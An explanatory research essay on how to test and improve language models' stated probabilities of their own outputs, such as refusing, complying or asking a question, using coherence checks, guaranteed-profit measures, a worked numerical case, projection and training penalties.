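In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to generate random numbers from 24 families of distributions. Training on the exact probability of each possible next token worked about as well as training on many sampled numbers. On distributions outside the training set, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four. Answers to requests like "name a random city" also became more varied. Some models became worse at other tasks, particularly arithmetic.

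Training of this kind can make a stated distribution an accurate self-forecast, but only where the prompt or context supplies a distribution to match. A user who wants to know how often a model refuses a request or recommends a product usually has no such target in mind, so the estimate has to change to fit the outputs.

The self-modeling experiments train estimates in this direction, but the training can also change the outputs. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* mostly used behaviour recorded before training as the correct answers, on the assumption that small updates would not change it much. Updating the record during training made no significant difference. Blandfort and Pawar, however, found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour did change that behaviour. The model's predictions improved for the kinds of behaviour in the record but little for other kinds,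 and they partly described the model as it was before training.

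## How can a model be held to the accuracy criterion in practice?

An evaluator can ask a model to estimate its chances of giving each of several related outputs, calculate whether another set of estimates would be closer to the true chances, whatever they are, and then sample the model's outputs to see how far off its estimates are. The procedure below combines published methods that researchers have tried separately, mostly on forecasts and factual questions. None of the experiments described here uses all of them to test a model's estimates of its own outputs.

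### Before asking for any estimates

The evaluator first fixes the prompt, the sampling settings and the parser. For example, a model might refuse a request, carry it out, or answer with a question. The parser then needs a rule for mixed responses, such as those that refuse half of the request and complete the rest, and a separate category for responses that fit none of the three outcomes.

How an evaluator classifies partial refusals can determine which model scores higher. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then made the same requests in fresh sessions. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted 88.9% of its responses correctly and Llama 3.1 405B predicted 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8% and Llama stayed at 79.7%. An evaluator who chose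 the classification rule after seeing the responses could therefore choose which of these two models scored higher.

Parsers built for other purposes can also discard the wrong responses. When Matta and colleagues measure how often a model's sampled answers agree, they leave out refusals and responses that ran out of tokens. That makes sense for factual questions. But if a model refuses 90% of the time, complies 5% of the time and asks a question 5% of the time, leaving out refusals would raise the measured rates of complying and asking to 50% each.

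The next step is to list events whose logical relations are known. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) turn three mutually exclusive labels into ten questions. For each label, they ask whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth question is which label applies. For refusals, three of the questions would be whether the model will refuse, whether it will not refuse, and whether it will either comply or ask something. The last two describe the same event only if every response must be a refusal, compliance or a question, so the wording has to match the parser's categories.

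If a language model writes the questions, they need to be checked. Paleka and colleagues used another model call to reject sets of questions that lacked the intended relation, such as a pair whose supposed negation was not quite the opposite of the original question.

Finally, the evaluator writes down which chance assignments are possible. An evaluator with no special knowledge of the model includes every assignment of non-negative chances that add up to 1, while one who knows more can use a smaller set. The evaluator should choose the set before seeing the estimates, because the same estimates can pass with one set and fail with another.

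### Asking for the estimates

Each question goes into its own session, as in Andrews and Sarkar's stock experiment, so that no answer can influence the next. The output also needs its own session, because an estimate in the conversation can change it. Asking for all the probabilities at once may give better estimates, but it would hide the inconsistencies that users encounter when they ask one question at a time.

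The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the model's estimate. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied and whether it did not, and measured how far the two probabilities were from summing to 1. The average gap was 0.293 when they used the probability of "yes" as the first token, and 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out. If the test is meant to protect users who read the model's answer, it should use the written probabilities.

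Small random differences between answers can look like incoherence. Suppose a model's estimates for three exclusive outcomes are coherent on average, but each varies independently between sessions with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their total will typically miss 1 by about 0.028, which allows a guaranteed profit of about 0.009 per unit staked. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues put every question twice to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's gap of 0.064 was about five times what the variation between repeats would produce.

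A model's estimates can also vary with the wording of the request. *Latent Coherence* (2026) separates this variation from the inconsistency that persists across wordings. Of seven leading models, two were coherent to within about two percentage points on average, and three had persistent inconsistencies whose size varied from question to question. Within every model, large inconsistencies were a sign of inaccurate answers.

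Some requests will not produce a usable number. Andrews and Sarkar repeated each request until they got a valid probability, and most of their 4,744 retries with GPT-OSS-120B followed rate limits or service errors. In a test about harmful requests, the model might instead decline to give an estimate. Repeating the question until it answers would select for sessions in which it is unusually willing to answer, so the evaluator should report how often it declined.

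### Measuring the chances

The evaluator then runs the original prompt many times and counts the outcomes. Three responses are far too few, because they cannot produce a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, whatever the true chance of refusal is. Gondil collected about three per request, one for each of three wordings, so the observed rate was nearly always 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Almost no request had a rate between 40% and 60%, but this does not support Gondil's conclusion that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. A request that a model refuses exactly half the time would appear to be always or never refused in a quarter of such tests.

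Too few draws also make the estimates look less accurate than they are, because random error in the observed frequencies adds to the squared distance. For chances of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, this error adds 0.012 on average with 16 draws and 0.0004 with 500.

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can skip some of the sampling. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calculates a refusal probability by adding up the probabilities of a fixed list of phrases, including "I cannot" and "It is not appropriate". This is fast, but it misses refusals worded differently, and a listed phrase such as "No," can also begin an ordinary answer. If a list contains both a phrase and a longer one that starts with it, the sum counts some responses twice. Sorting a few hundred sampled responses by hand would show how much these errors matter for a given prompt.

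### A worked case

Suppose a model estimates its chances of refusing, complying and asking a question at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the measured chances are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. These numbers are invented, but a total above 1 is realistic, since Jev's probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average. Assume that every response is one of these three kinds and that their chances could be any that add up to 1.

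The evaluator calculates three quantities:

1. **Distance to the coherent set.** The estimates exceed 1 by 0.2 in total, so projection subtracts 0.0667 from each. The squared distance is 3 × 0.0667² = 0.0133, which is the guaranteed reduction in squared error.
2. **Guaranteed profit.** A bettor sells the forecaster one bet on each outcome for a total of 1.20 and pays out 1. The profit is 0.20 on 3 units staked, or 0.0667 per unit.
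3. **Distance to the measured chances.** The squared error is 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345.

The first two quantities are available before anyone runs the prompt, but the third requires the measured chances. The table compares the original estimates with three alternatives.

| Estimates | Refuse | Comply | Ask | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.345 |
| After projection | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.332 |
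| Each divided by the total | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.354 |
| All equal | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.482 |

The guaranteed gain is only about 4% of the squared error. The model's main mistake is giving refusal roughly even odds when it is nearly certain, and no check of the three estimates against each other can reveal that.

Dividing each estimate by the total, a common way to make probabilities add up to 1, makes the estimates less accurate here. It lowers the largest estimate the most, and that estimate was already too low. If the model always complied, dividing would reduce the squared error from 0.70 to 0.681, slightly better than the 0.687 from projection. Only projection improves accuracy whatever the chances are.

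Asking the model about one more event can expose a larger inconsistency. Suppose the model also gives "the response will not refuse" a chance of 0.4. A bettor can buy that bet for 0.40 and sell the bets on complying and asking for a total of 0.70. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.30 on 3 units staked. The guaranteed profit per unit therefore rises from 0.0667 to 0.10. Because the result depends on which events are included, tests are comparable only if they use the same list of events.

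Squared distance can be used even when a model's estimates don't add up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Me, Myself, and π* uses to compare distributions, assumes that they do. If a model answered 1 to all three questions, the divergence formula would give −0.39, which looks better than the 0 for perfectly accurate estimates.

The evaluator should report how far the estimates are from the nearest coherent ones, as well as whether they pass, because almost no real estimates are exactly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this distance for language models, using a version of probability theory in which a statement can be true, false or neither. Hardly any sets of answers were exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment needed was 1.5 percentage points for questions about the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical uses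 of drugs and 6.2 for definitions of words. The worked case needs an adjustment of 6.7 points, by the same kind of average.

### Why accuracy might be enough

A developer could require a model's estimates to be undominated and ignore betting. Steeger gives two reasons to prefer this when the estimates are of chances. A cautious person may turn down a fair bet, so willingness to bet is an unreliable guide to their estimates. And when nobody can find out the true chance, nobody can settle a bet on it. Neither problem affects the accuracy criterion. The estimates 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 are further from the truth than they need to be, whether or not anyone would sell three bets for 1.20.

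The accuracy criterion also avoids a dispute about what a model believes. Matta and colleagues point out that inconsistent confidence scores have two possible explanations: the model's beliefs are incoherent, or the scores don't represent its beliefs. An evaluator who judges a model's numbers only as approximations of its output chances doesn't have to choose between these explanations.

These advantages concern why estimates should be coherent more than how to calculate their incoherence. A developer who rejects the betting argument can still use the profit a bettor could guarantee against a model's estimates to measure how far those estimates are from coherent ones.

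### What accuracy dominance does not catch

Equal estimates of 1/3 pass both criteria, although their squared error of 0.482 is larger than that of the incoherent estimates. A model could give the same three numbers for every prompt and never fail either one. Extreme answers can also pass some tests easily. On the two-step questions of Matta and colleagues, stated confidence in the full answer was on average within 0.06 of the product of the confidence in each step, but only because nearly all the values were close to 1, which makes their product close to 1 as well.

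The result also depends on which chances count as possible. Suppose the company has published that the model refuses this request at least 60% of the time. The estimates 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 then dominate the equal estimates, because their squared error is lower by at least 0.107 for every chance assignment that remains possible. For the measured chances, the squared error falls from 0.482 to 0.135.

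Sampling narrows the set of possibilities further, and with enough samples the criterion requires the estimates to be almost exactly right. When the set is wide, the criterion requires little more than that the estimates add up properly.

Two evaluators could therefore disagree about the same estimates without either miscalculating, because they disagree about whose knowledge should define the set. Steeger asks whether people could tell, from what they know, that other estimates would be more accurate. A model without access to the company's published figure could not have used it, so its equal estimates are acceptable by this standard, but a user who has the figure has good reason to reject them.

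A further difficulty is that people act on estimates. Steeger sets this aside and defends the criterion only as a standard for how well estimates represent the chances. When there are finitely many possible outputs, undominated estimates protect a user from a sure loss on bets about those outputs, but not from bettors who know more. Someone who has sampled the model can pay 0.333, the equal estimate, for a bet on refusal that is worth 0.9. The buyer gains 0.567 on average, compared with 0.40 at the model's original price of 0.5, so the seller loses more on average at the coherent price. This is not a Dutch book, because the buyer loses one time in ten.

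Users can also ask questions that were not in the test. When Li and colleagues used first-token probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B gave less than 0.5 to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A program that acts only when a probability is above 0.5 would do nothing in those cases, whether someone asked about the statement or its negation. Passing a test on three outcomes is no evidence about pairs like these unless the test included them.

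### Repairing the estimates by projection

A service could correct the model's estimates before showing them to users. When a user asked for the chance of refusal, a program would also ask the model for the chances of the other outcomes in separate sessions, project the answers onto the closed convex hull, and return the corrected number. This requires several model calls instead of one, but no training and no knowledge of the true chances.

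However, the guarantee covers only the total squared error. In the worked case, projection lowers the estimate for refusal from 0.5 to 0.433, further from the measured 0.9. The squared error for refusal rises from 0.16 to 0.218, so the improvement in the total comes entirely from the other two estimates. A user who prepares a backup plan whenever the estimated chance of refusal is above 0.45 would correctly prepare one with the original estimate, but not with the projected one.

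If the estimate for refusal matters most, the service can give errors in that estimate more weight. With four times the weight, the projection subtracts 0.022 from refusal and 0.089 from each of the others. This still guarantees a lower weighted error, but it cannot raise the refusal estimate towards 0.9, because the three numbers contain no evidence that refusal is so likely.

The evidence is mixed on whether projection helps with decisions. Dragonevskiy tried it on a small model's answers to factual questions. For claims paired with their negations, the share of answers on the right side of 0.5 rose from 52.7% to 61.2%, but for pairs of reworded questions it fell.

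A model's internal representations may also yield better probabilities than the ones it writes. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracts coherent estimates from these representations by requiring the estimates to obey the probability axioms. The results were better for models whose written probabilities were already more coherent. The method requires access to the model's internal representations.

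Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, recommend testing any correction to a model's confidence on new data before adopting it. Projection doesn't need such a test to show that it lowers total squared error, but a correction based on past frequencies does, because the frequencies may have changed. They also found that lower squared error did not always lead to better decisions about which answers to send for review, so anyone who wants better decisions has to test those too.

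The test is a betting game. An imaginary bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes part of it on each new prompt. The bettor wins when a proposed correction to the model's probability estimates lowers the squared error, and loses when the correction raises it. If the correction doesn't help on average, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the bettor has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 units. An evaluator who tests a single correction and adopts it only if the bettor reaches 20 units therefore has at most a 5% risk of adopting one that doesn't help. The bets are easy to settle because they are about recorded results.

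### Training against guaranteed profit

Training could remove the need to correct each answer. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty alongside other training signals. Andrews and Sarkar add that the linear program scores a whole set of answers exactly, while ordinary training often rewards one answer at a time and so does little to make a model take related questions into account.

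The penalty is not enough by itself. For three exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, it is a third of the difference between the estimates' total and 1. In the worked case, it pushes all three estimates down equally until they add up to 1. It is also zero for estimates of 1/3 each, so a model can eliminate the penalty by learning to give those estimates for every prompt.

In Dragonevskiy's experiments, described earlier, two of the four runs with the profit penalty and no Brier penalty collapsed. All four used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Their median guaranteed profit on claims and their negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training on facts alone, but their average accuracy on new facts was 78.9% instead of 86.2%. Adding a Brier penalty brought the profit to 0.0015 and accuracy to 84.8%, slightly above the 83.2% for models trained without either penalty.

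The combined method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, where five of six runs were stable. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one of four runs collapsed, but none of four more runs with different weights on the two penalties did.

These results warrant caution because they come from one researcher's experiments on small models, with four to ten runs in most comparisons. The main experiment only just met its stability standard of eight good runs out of ten. The test claims came from the same templates as the training claims, so the models may have learned to be consistent only about sentences of that form. Two of four runs collapsed, which shows that collapse can happen but not how often it would happen in a larger model. The stronger reason to expect collapse is that the formula gives uninformative answers a perfect score.

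All the training was on whether claims were true. When a model instead estimates how likely it is to produce a given output, its own sampled outputs can replace the answer key. Estimates that equal the true chances minimize both the accuracy and coherence penalties, and with enough samples for every prompt, the accuracy penalty alone would be sufficient in principle.

The profit penalty would be most useful where samples are scarce. A developer can't draw hundreds of responses to every prompt that users might send, and some outputs are too rare to appear in the samples. The logical relations between events are the same for all these prompts, so the developer can penalize inconsistent estimates without sampling responses to them.
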